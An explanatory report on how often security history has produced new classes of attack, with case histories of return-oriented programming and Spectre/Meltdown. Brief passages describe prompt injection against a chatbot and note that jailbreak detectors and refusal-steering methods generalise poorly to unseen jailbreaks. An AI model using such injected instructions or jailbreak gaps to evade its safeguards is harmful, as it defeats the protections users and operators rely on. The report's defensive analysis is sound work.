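# How often computer security history has produced genuinely new classes of attack

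## What counts as a new class of attack

Computer security means keeping computers, and the information on them, under the control of the people entitled to it. An attack is an attempt to break that control. Most attackers reuse methods that other people have already described, and most defences are designed to stop those methods. Occasionally, someone finds a method that no existing defence stops. The number of times this has happened varies greatly depending on the definition of "new".

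### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone break its security rules. An exploit is a working use of one or more vulnerabilities. For example, many front doors have a spring latch with a sloped face, which someone can push back by sliding a stiff card into the gap. The exposed latch is the vulnerability, and using the card to open the door is the exploit.

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a mechanism and that the same kind of defence can stop. A burglar who pushes back a door's sloped latch with a strip of plastic instead of a card is using a variant, a new member of an existing class. A deadbolt stops both attacks because it has no slope to push against. Copying the key belongs to another class, because a copied key opens a deadbolt. A primitive is a basic capability or move from which attackers build whole attacks, such as moving the latch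 without a key or getting into the building's hallway.

The standard example in computing is writing past the end of a buffer. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data of a certain size, such as a user name. If the program copies input into the buffer without checking the length, a long input overwrites whatever comes after the buffer in memory. *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009) treats the buffer's size as a boundary that the programmer meant to enforce and the attacker crosses. The missing check is the vulnerability. One exploit crashes the program, while a more powerful one makes it run instructions the attacker chose. The primitive in both is the ability to write where the program should not allow it.

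Buffer overflows have variants too. In one that Christey and Harris describe, the program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the space that holds it, so the program sets aside too little memory and the buffer overflows. Some defences work against the whole group. Compilers can add a check that detects an overflow, and processors can block the running of instructions from memory meant for data.

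Other writers use some of these words differently. MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that maintains several of the public catalogues the security industry relies on. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a "weakness" as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability, and a "variant" as a weakness tied to a particular type of product, often to one programming language. This meaning of "variant" doesn't depend on whether the weakness is new.

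### One class or dozens

CVE North Stars' *Vulnerability Classes* repeats a textbook's description of a class as "a mental device to conceptualize software flaws". People can define classes as broadly or as narrowly as they like, and the number of classes changes accordingly.

Attacks in which a program treats untrusted input as a command, usually called injection, can be counted as one class, nine or 38, depending on how they are grouped. They are one class if defined by their common mechanism. Christey and Harris explain that data and instructions travel in one stream, and something in the data causes the receiving program to read part of it as an instruction. MITRE's *CWE-74*, the entry for injection in a public dictionary of weaknesses, has nine direct sub-entries. They include command injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page and other people's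 browsers run it. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking from a non-profit foundation for software security, groups 38 entries from the same dictionary under injection.

Counting at the coarse level hides differences between attacks. MITRE's examples for the injection entry include Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software, and prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in the text it reads as if they came from its user. Neither would count as new at this level. MITRE discourages analysts from assigning actual vulnerabilities to such a general entry, and Christey and Harris warn that researchers can miss innovations by misdiagnosing them as a common issue.

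Fine-grained labels mislead in the opposite direction, by making old weaknesses look new. In 2025, OWASP introduced the category "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". It holds 24 weaknesses, including "failing open", where a program that hits an error grants access instead of denying it. Christey and Harris already listed that weakness in 2009.

A flaw also doesn't have to belong to a single class. *Vulnerability Analysis*, a paper circulated in an international standards group, allows one vulnerability to fall into several. Animal taxonomy, which Bishop and Bailey (1996) use as their example of a classification in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, instead gives each animal a single position in a tree.

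A workable level of detail must depend on the purpose of the count. MITRE (2020) faced the same problem with ATT&CK, its catalogue of what attackers do once they target an organisation. It chose a middle level because broad models of the stages of an attack do not connect to particular defences, while databases of individual exploits give little idea of when anyone would use one. When a new behaviour turns up, MITRE's editors can create a new technique, add a sub-technique or widen an existing entry. They normally put the behaviour in an existing entry if neither the way attackers carry it out nor the way defenders detect or prevent it is conceptually different.

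The definition of an attack class above rests on the same reasoning, since it ties each class to a kind of defence. Under that definition, several of the nine injection sub-entries arguably merge, because keeping data separate from commands stops them all. People could still disagree about when two defences are of the same kind.

### Three tests and three counts

Three tests can separate a new class from a variant.

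The precedent test is whether anyone had published the mechanism before. Microsoft has used a version of it in a programme that pays outside researchers for ways round its protections. Under the programme's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms*, a method is novel only if Microsoft does not know of it and no prior work describes it. Historians cannot check what a company knew, so they can use only the published record. That standard excludes many announcements. Jericho, a security blogger, complained in 2006 that people had claimed three new vulnerability classes in under a year, although the industry still had no accepted list of classes. Two of the three were flaws that Microsoft had found and removed internally, and Jericho was still asking for the details of all three.

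A method passes the assumption test if it defeated something defenders relied on. JIT spraying is an example. By 2010, two widely used protections made it hard for attackers to run their own instructions. One stopped the processor from running instructions stored as data, and the other shuffled the layout of memory so that attackers could not predict where anything was. But many programs contain a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns scripts into machine instructions while the program is running, and so has to produce memory that the processor can run. Microsoft's *New Bounty Program Details* (2013) recounts that Dionysus Blazakis showed in 2010 that an attacker could influence enough of those instructions to get around both protections.

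A method passes the defence test if stopping it took a new kind of defence, rather than a repair or a wider use of an old one. JIT spraying passes because several software makers responded by building protections into JIT compilers, which the older measures did not cover.

These tests lead to three counts. The strict count includes only methods that pass all three tests. The middle count drops the precedent test, so it also includes methods that combine known parts to achieve a result defenders thought was ruled out. The loose count includes any technique published under a new name.

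| Count | No published precedent for the mechanism | Defeats an assumption defenders relied on | Needs a new kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Required | Required | Required |
| Middle | Not required | Required | Required |
| Loose | Not required | Not required | Not required |

JIT spraying probably belongs in the middle count. Its use of the compiler was new, but attackers had for years been filling memory with copies of their own instructions to improve the odds that execution would land on one. Even a method with no precedent can belong only in the loose count if existing defences stop it.

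This criterion is the report's own, and no standards body counts new classes of attack this way. There is a precedent for grading novelty in Microsoft's mitigation bypass bounty, which offers up to $100,000 for a fundamental advance that gets past all current protections, up to $45,000 for a bypass that exploits a protection's design, and up to $15,000 for one that exploits a mistake in its implementation. Microsoft's *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* (2013) explains that a new technique is worth more than an individual bug because the company can learn from it how to defend against an entire class of attack. These amounts reflect a discovery's value to one company, which is only loosely related to how new it is.

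Almost any attack has a forerunner if its mechanism is described vaguely enough, so the precedent test requires a description specific enough for a defender to act on. The defence test takes time, because new defences can arrive months or years after the attack, so verdicts on recent attacks are provisional.

### Which part of the attack is new

People also use "new attack" to mean different things, including an attack that exploits a new type of flaw. In *Speculative Execution Bounty Launch*, Misner (2018) wrote for Microsoft that speculative execution was "truly a new class of vulnerabilities". These flaws, which researchers had disclosed two months earlier, come from processors that work ahead on a guess. Microsoft offered up to $250,000 for a new category of such attacks and up to $25,000 for another instance of a known category.

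An exploitation technique is a way of using flaws, and it can be new even when the flaws are old. JIT spraying, for example, needs an ordinary memory flaw to start from, but it made many such flaws easier to exploit. It would therefore be absent from a count of vulnerability types but included in a count of techniques, along with many others that start from the same few flaws.

Sometimes only the target is new. One of MITRE's examples of injection involves a chatbot that explains entries in MITRE's dictionary of weaknesses. The program pastes a visitor's text into its request to the language model, and the visitor adds an extra instruction. MITRE classifies this as an old weakness in a new kind of component. In other cases only the delivery route is new, as when familiar malicious code arrives through a supplier the victim trusts. In 2025, OWASP widened one of its categories from outdated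 components to failures anywhere in the chain of software dependencies, build systems and distribution.

Attacks that use a new target or a new route normally add only to the loose count. They reach the middle count when they break an assumption that defences depend on, such as the assumption that a genuine update from a known supplier is safe to install, and restoring security requires a new kind of defence.

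### Publication, demonstration and use

An attack class can be dated from at least three events: when someone first publishes the idea, when someone first shows that it works on a real system, and when someone first uses it against a victim. These events can be far apart, and their order can vary.

Attackers sometimes use a technique before anyone publishes it. Microsoft (2018) wrote that, before it offered a bounty for bypasses, it had relied more heavily on studying exploits found in real attacks, so its defences lagged behind the techniques in use. It created the bounty to learn of techniques earlier. In other cases, a technique is published first and attackers then adopt it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ATT&CK draws on published research as well as incident reports because attackers often start using new techniques quickly.

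First use is the hardest of these dates to establish. According to MITRE's ATT&CK design document, the vast majority of incidents that organisations discover never become public. The catalogue therefore has a status for techniques that researchers have published but no public or private source has reported in use. The actual first use of an attack may be much earlier than its first known use.

The choice of date can move a case from one count to another. If a theorist publishes an attack and an engineer makes it practical ten years later, the engineer's version fails the precedent test. It still belongs in the middle count if it defeats an assumption that defenders were still relying on. First publication is the natural date for the strict count, which depends on the published record, but defenders have more reason to care about first use.

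### Why the rate matters, and which rate

The closed-set assumption is that attackers will build all future attacks from primitives already known. Under this assumption, a defence that learns or lists those primitives should cover future attacks. The attacks themselves can be new, as long as their parts are known.

Some defences for AI systems depend on an even narrower set. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors trained on particular jailbreaks are accurate on those but not guaranteed to be accurate on others. *Steering Beyond the Support* similarly criticises methods that adjust a model's internal activity to make it refuse, because they depend on a fixed and limited training set while real jailbreaks keep changing.

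A base rate is how often an event has happened in the past, per year or per case, used as a starting estimate for the future. If new primitives have hardly ever appeared, the closed-set assumption is reasonable for the lifetime of most defences, but if one has appeared every few years, a long-lived defence is likely to face one. The strict count is the most relevant to this assumption because a mechanism without precedent is the most likely source of a new primitive. The middle count also matters, because an attacker who combines known parts into a result that defenders thought impossible defeats the defence even though the closed-set assumption holds.

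"How often" can also mean either the share of attacks that belong to a new class or the number of new classes per year. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year sees 10,000 attacks and two new classes, each of which attackers use ten times. New classes then account for 20 of the 10,000 attacks, or 0.2 per cent. If a later year sees 40,000 attacks and four new classes, again with ten uses each, the number of new classes per year has doubled but their share of attacks has halved to 0.1 per cent.

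In practice, old classes do add to the total. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025) reports that public vulnerability records for cross-site scripting rose by more than 3,000 in a year, and those for SQL injection, which targets database queries, by almost 1,000. Part of the rise comes from changes in how MITRE's contributors label their records. These are also records of flaws, and the number of flaws doesn't necessarily rise and fall with the number of attacks. Microsoft reported in 2018 that the number of vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks had fallen steadily for eight years. When the total shrinks, the share of new attacks can rise even if no more of them are invented.

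The two rates suit different decisions. A company that screens millions of messages a day can use the share of attacks that belong to new classes to estimate how much a filter for known attacks will miss in a typical week. An engineer choosing a design that must last ten years needs the number of new classes per year, because a single new class can defeat the design even if it makes up a small fraction of all attacks.

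## Case history: return-oriented programming

Return-oriented programming lets an attacker control a program using only instructions that the program already contains. Hovav Shacham, a computer scientist, published the technique in 2007. Processor makers and operating-system vendors were by then adopting a protection meant to stop attackers from running their own code, and the technique bypassed it. Whether it was a new class of attack is harder to decide. Shacham and his co-authors later wrote a section headed "What Is Not Our Contribution", which credits other people with many of the parts.

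### From inserted code to reused code

The history of return-oriented programming begins with memory flaws such as the buffer overflow. An attacker who exploits one must both divert the program from its normal course and make it do what the attacker wants.

The usual target was the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps track of work in progress. When one function calls another, on many machines the program stores a return address on the stack, which is the location where the processor should resume afterwards. An overflow can overwrite that address. In the classic attack, the attacker's input also contained machine instructions, and the new return address pointed to them. The program then ran those instructions with its own permissions.

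Defenders tried to prevent the second task. A programmer known as Solar Designer wrote an early patch that stopped the processor from running anything stored on the stack. A more complete rule, W⊕X, allows memory to be writable or executable but never both. Input has to arrive in writable memory, so the processor will not run it. The PaX project built W⊕X for Linux, and OpenBSD added a similar protection. AMD and Intel then added a setting to their processors that marks memory as non-executable, and Microsoft used it in Windows XP. W⊕X is one of the two protections that JIT spraying bypassed in 2010.

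W⊕X does not protect the return address, so an attacker can still redirect the program, and the program's own instructions have to be executable. Nearly every Unix program also loads the standard C library, or libc, which contains functions that call the operating system. An attacker can point the return address at one of those functions and arrange its inputs on the stack. This is called a return-into-libc attack, and it inserts no code.

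### The lineage before 2007

*Return-Oriented Programming*, the fuller paper by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues that replaced Shacham's original, dates this idea to 1997 at the latest and lists what other people added over the next decade. Some of that work was on x86, the processor design found in most desktop computers, and some on SPARC, a very different design from Sun.

| Year | Who | Step |
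|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Solar Designer | Ran code already in memory instead of inserting any |
| 1997 | Newsham | Used short runs of instructions as well as whole library functions |
| 1999 | McDonald | Chained several library calls together on SPARC |
| 2000–2001 | Newsham, then Nergal | Chained library calls on x86 |
| 2000–2001 | Gera | Made reused code repeat in an unconditional loop |
| 2005 | Krahmer | Used only short runs of instructions |
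| 2007 | Shacham | Achieved arbitrary computation without inserting code |

McDonald's contribution matters most for judging what came later. On many systems, a program can change the permissions on its own memory through the operating system. McDonald showed that an attacker could use a short stretch of reused code to make this change and then run inserted code as before. Attackers have therefore had a published way around W⊕X on those systems since 1999.

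The two papers describe Krahmer's work differently. In 2007, Shacham called it the closest forerunner of his own but wrote that it still depended on particular library functions. The later paper credits Krahmer with being the first to use short instruction sequences exclusively. On either account, the state of the art in 2005 was very close to the technique that became famous two years later.

### What Shacham added

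Until 2007, code-reuse attacks mostly called one function after another, and the attacker could not easily make the program test a value and choose what to do next. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) presented an attack that removed this limit and did not call any functions.

Shacham's building blocks were sequences of two or three instructions, each ending in a return. A return sends the processor to the next address on the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can chain the sequences together. Shacham combined them into what he called gadgets, each of which might load a value from memory, do arithmetic, or branch depending on a result. Together the gadgets were Turing-complete, meaning they could perform any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory.

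Many of these sequences were unintended. Instructions on x86 vary in length and have no markers between them, so a processor that starts in the middle of one instruction reads different instructions. Shacham compared this to English printed without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address" and "head" running across "the address". He found thousands of usable sequences in one version of libc. Deleting dangerous functions from the library would not remove the sequences.

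Shacham's argument relied on peculiarities of x86, and he pointed out that processors with fixed-length instructions lack its accidental instruction sequences. But in 2008 Buchanan, Shacham and others showed that these processors were vulnerable too, by building a complete set of gadgets on SPARC, whose instructions are all the same length. By 2011, according to Roemer and colleagues, researchers had extended the technique to four more processor designs, including the ARM chips used in phones.

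Roemer and colleagues nonetheless claim only to have shown that an attacker can achieve Turing-completeness without inserting code. The result has theoretical interest as an argument against W⊕X, but they see practical interest only on machines where an attacker cannot change the memory permissions, such as the iPhone and the Sequoia AVC Advantage voting machine. On other machines, McDonald's two-stage method was already enough, because the inserted code can perform any computation. They credit Solar Designer and the others in the table for exploits on those machines.

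Many researchers came to call every attack that reuses code "return-oriented programming", including the older return-into-libc attacks. A historian who dated code reuse from the first use of that term would place its origin ten years too late.

### Why vendors adopted W⊕X anyway

Code reuse was public knowledge when AMD, Intel and Microsoft adopted W⊕X, and the people who designed the protection knew about it too. PaX's designers listed three things an attacker might do with a memory flaw: run new code, run existing code out of its original order, or run existing code in its original order on data the attacker has chosen. W⊕X addresses only the first of these.

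Shacham's explanation is that people thought return-into-libc was a weaker attack than inserting code because it seemed to allow only straight-line execution, and because maintainers could in principle weaken it further by removing useful functions from libc. Roemer and colleagues repeat these reasons more tentatively and add that people may have expected W⊕X to make exploitation harder, even if it didn't prevent it.

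Defenders knew before 2007 that attackers could reuse existing code, but they assumed that reuse gave only limited control. Shacham's result that year showed this assumption was wrong. McDonald had already weakened it by showing how to turn limited reuse into unlimited control wherever memory permissions could change. The assumption was most plausible on systems that also locked those permissions, as PaX tried to do. These systems had the strictest versions of W⊕X, and Shacham's result weakened them most.

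W⊕X closed off the simplest way to use a memory flaw, so return-oriented programming doesn't show that adopting it was a mistake. Vendors also combined it with address randomisation, which hinders reused and inserted code alike. JIT spraying evaded both protections. Roemer and colleagues conclude that a protection without a proof of what it prevents may provide less security than its designers intended.

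### The variant without returns

Researchers soon proposed defences against the new technique, several of which looked for its most obvious feature, the return instruction. In *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns* (2010), Checkoway, Davi and colleagues sort these defences by what they check.

Some defenses watched for too many returns in quick succession. Two of these systems raised an alarm after three consecutive sequences of five or fewer instructions, each ending in a return. Other defenses checked that every return matched an earlier call, often by keeping a protected second copy of the return addresses, called a shadow stack. Still others changed the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, so that programs contained no return instructions for attackers to use.

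Checkoway and colleagues defeated all of these defenses by finding other combinations of instructions that, like a return, look up the next address and jump to it. Such combinations are much rarer than returns, so the researchers reused one as a hub, and every other sequence jumped back to it. They built Turing-complete sets of gadgets this way on x86 computers running Linux and on ARM devices running Android. The attack requires a flaw that lets the attacker initially take control without using a return.

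The researchers considered whether defenders could extend the alarms to cover suspicious jumps as well as returns. They thought this might work against their own attack, but warned that it risked a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers kept switching to other instructions. They instead recommended control-flow integrity (CFI), which lets a program follow only the paths its design permits and so doesn't depend on recognising a particular attack. CFI was already a research idea, and Roemer and colleagues cite work on it from 2006. However, it was complex and slowed programs down, problems the simpler defences had tried to avoid.

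### How control-flow integrity has fared

Vendors adopted the recommendation slowly and only in part. According to Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024), in *SoK*, all of the most common operating systems supported some form of CFI by 2024. No general method can work out exactly where every jump in a program should go, so the versions in use rely on approximations and are weaker than ideal CFI. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, first released in 2014, uses a coarse approximation. When a program looks up a function's address while running, Control Flow Guard checks only whether the address belongs to any function on a single approved list. Finer schemes also require the function to accept the right types of data, which leaves an attacker far fewer possible targets.

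Becker and colleagues examined more than 77,000 files from 33 versions of Android to see how many used control-flow integrity. On Google's Pixel 7, 7 per cent of programs and 17 per cent of libraries had the main form of protection. On the Xiaomi 13, the figures were 48 and 65 per cent. But every protected program relied on at least one unprotected library, and Android's scheme lets a program jump anywhere inside such a library. The researchers concluded that partial coverage brought almost no security benefit. Coverage was much wider on Windows. In a preview version of Windows 11, fewer than 3 per cent of files had no protection and 86 per cent had the finer-grained kind.

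#### Hardware support

Processor makers have since built some of these checks into their chips, which makes the checks faster and harder to tamper with. *CVA6-CFI* (2026), a paper on similar features for the open RISC-V processor design, describes the two main commercial versions. Intel's version keeps a shadow stack in write-protected memory and raises an error if a return address does not match the stored copy. It also requires calls and jumps to computed addresses to land on specially marked instructions, a feature called indirect branch tracking. ARM's version has a similar marking system, and it can protect returns by attaching a short cryptographic code to each return address and checking the code before using the address.

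Programs don't necessarily use shadow stacks, even on processors that support them. Linux kernel documentation posted on the patch-tracking site Patchew (2025) in December 2025 describes shadow stacks for Intel-type, ARM and RISC-V processors, but they are off by default when a program starts. Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, shows how long switching them on can take. According to Fedora's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026), its developers have compiled most of their software with the necessary markings since 2018, and Intel and AMD processors have supported the feature for several generations. The proposal to turn it on for all compatible programs was made only in July 2026.

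Fedora's steering committee approved the proposal that month by eight votes to none but postponed the switch by one release, according to the ticket for the vote, amoloney's *Change* (2026). Before the switch, developers must fix problems with Nvidia's graphics drivers and with add-on packages for the Python programming language. Firefox and Chrome are also not yet compatible, partly because of their just-in-time compilers. Under the proposal, a program that loads any incompatible library when it starts will run without the protection.

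The proposal also leaves out indirect branch tracking. Without it, the default protection will cover the 2007 attack but not the 2010 variant, because a shadow stack checks only returns and the variant was designed to avoid them. Fedora's developers present the shadow stack as groundwork for adding indirect branch tracking later.

#### What control-flow integrity misses

Where CFI is fully in place, it appears to work against the original technique. The summary of *Coroutine Frame-Oriented Programming*, a 2025 Black Hat talk about a way to get past CFI, concedes that CFI effectively stops classic return-oriented programming.

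That newer attack exploits coroutines, functions that can pause and resume later, which the C++ programming language gained in 2020. Bajo and Rossow (2025), in *Await() a Second*, found that programs keep the information needed to resume a coroutine in memory that an attacker can overwrite by exploiting a suitable flaw. By changing this information, the attacker can link whole functions together in ways that CFI accepts. Bajo explains in Michely (2025), *Connect and corrupt*, an article from the researchers' institute, that CFI is "static in time", meaning that each scheme covers the language as it stood when the scheme was built.

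The researchers started with 15 CFI schemes, but only seven could handle coroutines. Two of those gave partial protection and five gave none, and the attack bypassed all seven. As of August 2025, the researchers knew of no real attacker who had used it. They proposed changing how compilers store coroutines, which would close the gap without abandoning CFI.

A more basic limit is that CFI checks the path a program takes and ignores the data it works on. An attacker can sometimes do damage by changing only data, such as a value that records whether a user has special permissions, while the program stays on a permitted path. Becker and colleagues write that CFI generally cannot prevent these data-only attacks, and *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reviews a substantial literature on them. The attacks match the third item on the PaX designers' list, so the designers had named the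 broad category that CFI would miss before CFI was in use.

Return-oriented programming is still in use. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025) describes real-world adoption of CFI as inconsistent. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an AI model had used return-oriented programming in an exploit it wrote by itself against the FreeBSD operating system.

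### Grading the case

The result depends on which step in this history is tested as a possible new class of attack. The table shows the results of the three tests for the original idea of reusing code, Shacham's extension of it, and the variant without returns.

| Step | No published precedent | Defeats an assumption | Needs a new kind of defence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reuse, 1997 | Probably passes | Passes | Passes | Strict |
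| Arbitrary computation from reused code, 2007 | Doubtful | Passes | Passes narrowly | Middle |
| The same without returns, 2010 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Loose |

Code reuse has the best claim to be new in the strict sense. It let attackers run an attack without inserting code, so no amount of extra W⊕X could stop it. There are two reasons for caution. Roemer and colleagues date the idea to 1997 "at least", so an older example may exist. Also, few defenders at that point relied on the assumption that an attack must insert code, and most of the defence that code reuse defeats came later. An index of PaX documents dates the project's original design for non-executable memory to November 2000.

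One argument for treating Shacham's technique as a separate class is how much it changed what defenders had to worry about. *The Dynamics of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, written ten years later, calls the technique "the first systematic formulation of code reuse". Before 2007, defenders could treat the danger as a list of risky library functions and try to shorten it. Afterwards, an attacker could use any large body of code to perform arbitrary computation, so removing functions, which might have limited the older attack, did not stop the newer one.

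But both attacks use control of the stack to run code that is already there, and CFI is designed to stop both. On that basis they belong to the same class. Shacham's paper also had close precedents. Besides Krahmer's work, a February 2005 post on the Linux kernel mailing list, *the "Turing Attack"*, disputed PaX's account of what it could guarantee to stop. Its title suggests that people were already discussing general computation as a threat to PaX more than two years before Shacham's paper.

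These objections keep the 2007 technique out of the strict count. It stays in the middle count because defenders had assumed that reused code could run only in a straight line. The result is closest on the defence test, because researchers had already proposed CFI. But vendors had not deployed it, and neither W⊕X nor a smaller libc could be repaired to do the same job.

The 2010 attack is a variant. Checkoway and colleagues recommended a defence that had already been proposed, and they note that the PaX team suggested in 2003 that attackers might chain code with instructions other than returns. Related attacks have nevertheless been given their own names. A 2011 paper introduced jump-oriented programming as "a new class of code-reuse attack", followed by counterfeit object-oriented programming in 2015 and coroutine frame-oriented programming in 2025. The loose count would therefore include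 at least five new attacks from this family since 1997, compared with two in the middle count and one in the strict count.

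## Case history: speculative execution attacks

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let a program read secrets it has no permission to see. Unlike return-oriented programming, they can succeed without a memory flaw in the victim's software, because they exploit the way processors do work ahead of time. Intel (2018) wrote that a processor could be susceptible while still working within its specification.

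### Working ahead

Processors are much faster than memory, so they keep copies of recently used data in small internal stores called caches. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017) puts a read from main memory at about 200 clock cycles, the processor's basic unit of time. A read from the fastest cache takes about five.

Processors use out-of-order execution, which dates from the 1960s, to run later instructions whose inputs are ready while an earlier one waits for data. Many processors also use speculative execution. When a program could continue in more than one way, the processor guesses from past behaviour which way it will go and carries on. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the processor routinely gets nearly 200 instructions ahead.

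If the processor guesses right, it keeps the results and saves time. If the guess is wrong, or an earlier instruction turns out to be forbidden, the processor discards the results and resumes from the correct place. The program's own values then look as if the extra work had never happened. But data that the discarded instructions read can stay in the cache, where a later read of the same data will be faster. Anyone who can time those later reads can learn which data the discarded instructions read.

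*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that a processor can run an instruction that a program should never reach. The researchers wrote a short program that caused an error just before an instruction to read one of 256 blocks of memory, one for each value a byte can take. The error should have prevented the read. They set the value to 84, ran the program, and then timed reads of all 256 blocks. Only block 84 was fast, because the processor had already loaded it.

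In these attacks, timing is a side channel, an unintended source of information from which an attacker can infer a secret. Researchers use the term "transient execution" for speculative work that the processor discards.

### Five phases and two kinds of attack

Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, describe all these attacks with one outline:

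1. The attacker prepares the processor, for example by influencing its predictions or clearing part of its cache.
2. A trigger instruction starts to run. It will eventually cause the processor to discard the work that follows.
3. Before that happens, the following instructions handle a secret and leave a trace that depends on it.
4. The processor notices the problem and discards their results.
5. The attacker measures the trace and works out the secret.

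Spectre and Meltdown have different triggers. Spectre's is a wrong prediction by the processor. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading from it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will succeed, so when an invalid request arrives, it may read past the end of the list before the check has finished. In another version, the attacker steers the processor towards fragments of the victim's code that will leak data. Kocher and colleagues took this idea from return-oriented programming, but their attack doesn't need a memory flaw to divert the program.

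In Meltdown, an ordinary program tries to read memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. This causes a fault, an error that the processor raises when an instruction breaks a rule. Before raising it, vulnerable processors fetch the data and let the next few instructions use it. Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second, and found that the attack worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010.

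Meltdown and Spectre require different defences. Canella and colleagues explain that a processor can block Meltdown by replacing the forbidden data with a dummy value, as AMD's processors already did. That would not stop Spectre, which tricks the victim program into reading data it is allowed to read. Stopping Spectre means restricting predictions, or what the processor does with them, and processors depend on predictions for much of their speed.

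### Old parts

In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), Allison Randal, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls speculative execution attacks "a new class of vulnerabilities" and writes in the next sentence that the techniques behind them "were not new". The first description refers to the whole attack and the second to its parts, most of which had been public for years.

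In 1973, Butler Lampson described covert channels, in which two cooperating programs pass information through a part of the system not designed for communication. In a side channel, the victim leaks the information unintentionally. British intelligence had already used one in 1956, when it bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London and worked out its settings from the sound of the cipher machine's clicks.

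Paul Kocher, who later co-wrote the Spectre paper, showed in the mid-1990s that an attacker could recover a whole secret key by timing a computer as it decrypted messages. About ten years later, Daniel Bernstein and Colin Percival recovered keys from cache timing alone. Randal credits Percival with discussing the risks of combining caches with speculative execution and other speed-ups more than a decade before anyone showed how serious those risks were.

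There were other warnings about hardware. Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995), in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, pointed out that processors' protections received less scrutiny than software. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching data into a cache across privilege boundaries. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) reported that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the state of the branch predictor, the component that guesses which way a program will go. Spectre attacks later exploited this component.

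A 2013 attack showed that when a program tries to read kernel memory, the processor carries out much of the read before blocking it. The attack revealed the kernel's layout in memory but not its contents. Anders Fogh, a malware analyst who studied processors in his spare time, wondered whether the contents might leak too.

In July 2017, Fogh published his attempt to read forbidden memory. He showed that the processor kept working after a forbidden read and that this work left a measurable trace even though the processor discarded it. But the trace suggested that Intel's processor replaced the data with zero, so he called the result negative. He still warned that he had opened a "Pandora's box", because attackers might now learn from discarded work.

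### Several discoverers at once

Unknown to Fogh, Jann Horn had already succeeded. Horn worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered vulnerabilities. He found both attacks in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Horn (2018) states in *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel* that the team reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June.

Several researchers discovered Meltdown and Spectre independently within months of each other. Flashpoint, a security company, credits Horn, two researchers at Cyberus Technology and a team at Graz University of Technology with each discovering Meltdown independently. It credits Horn and a group from universities and a company with each discovering Spectre. Gruber (2018) quotes a *Wired* article in which Intel tells the Graz team that they are the fourth to report the new class of attack.

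Kocher told *Wired* that the timing was a "crazy coincidence" and that someone could have found the flaw years earlier. Fogh (2018) disagrees, arguing in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* that the discovery was "ripe". He compares processor research to mapping unknown territory, where everyone starts from the same published map and so tends to explore the same places next. In his account, published work surrounded Meltdown by the end of 2016.

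The discoverers were also less independent than they appear in the list. Fortune (2018) reports that a colleague pointed Horn to earlier research, which led to his breakthrough. According to the Taipei Times, the Graz researchers had noticed how hard people were working to get a protection into Linux and suspected that technology companies were secretly fixing something much bigger. If so, the response to Horn's private report may have helped prompt one of the later discoveries.

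Fogh's explanation fits the evidence better than coincidence, but it doesn't mean that experts could have forecast the attack. Specialists could see which area was worth exploring without knowing whether it contained an attack. In March 2017, Fogh visited Graz and suggested the idea to two researchers who would later help discover Meltdown. All three were very sceptical and decided to finish other projects first. Fogh also thinks most people in the field did not believe such a flaw existed.

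The vulnerable processors had been on sale for at least seven years, so the date of discovery depended more on the state of research than on when the flaw appeared. The rate at which new classes of attack are discovered therefore depends partly on how many people are looking and how good their tools are, and both can change.

### Predicting the variants

Once researchers understood the mechanism, they could predict many of its variants. Kocher and colleagues explained in their first paper that attackers could change how they cause speculation, for example by exploiting return instructions, or how they read the trace it leaves, for example by watching programs compete for the processor's arithmetic units. Other researchers soon published attacks of both kinds.

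Canella and colleagues made this kind of prediction systematic by building a classification tree, in which any untried combination of features appeared as a gap. They first separated Spectre attacks, which use a wrong prediction by the processor, from Meltdown attacks, which use a fault. They then divided the Spectre attacks by which predictor the attacker exploits and how the attacker trains it. They divided the Meltdown attacks by the type of fault and, for some faults, by the memory permission that the processor fails to enforce in time.

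Three of the predictors that Spectre attacks exploit learn from the past behaviour of branches, the points where a program can change course. An attacker can train each predictor from inside the victim program or from another program, using either a branch at the same address as the victim's or one at a different address that the predictor does not distinguish from it. That gives 12 combinations. On Intel processors, earlier researchers had demonstrated eight, and Canella and colleagues showed that the other four also worked.

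| Where the training happens | Predictor of whether a branch is taken | Predictor of a branch's destination | Predictor of return addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim program, same address | Known | New | Known |
| Victim program, different address | New | Known | Known |
| Another program, same address | New | Known | Known |
| Another program, different address | New | Known | Known |

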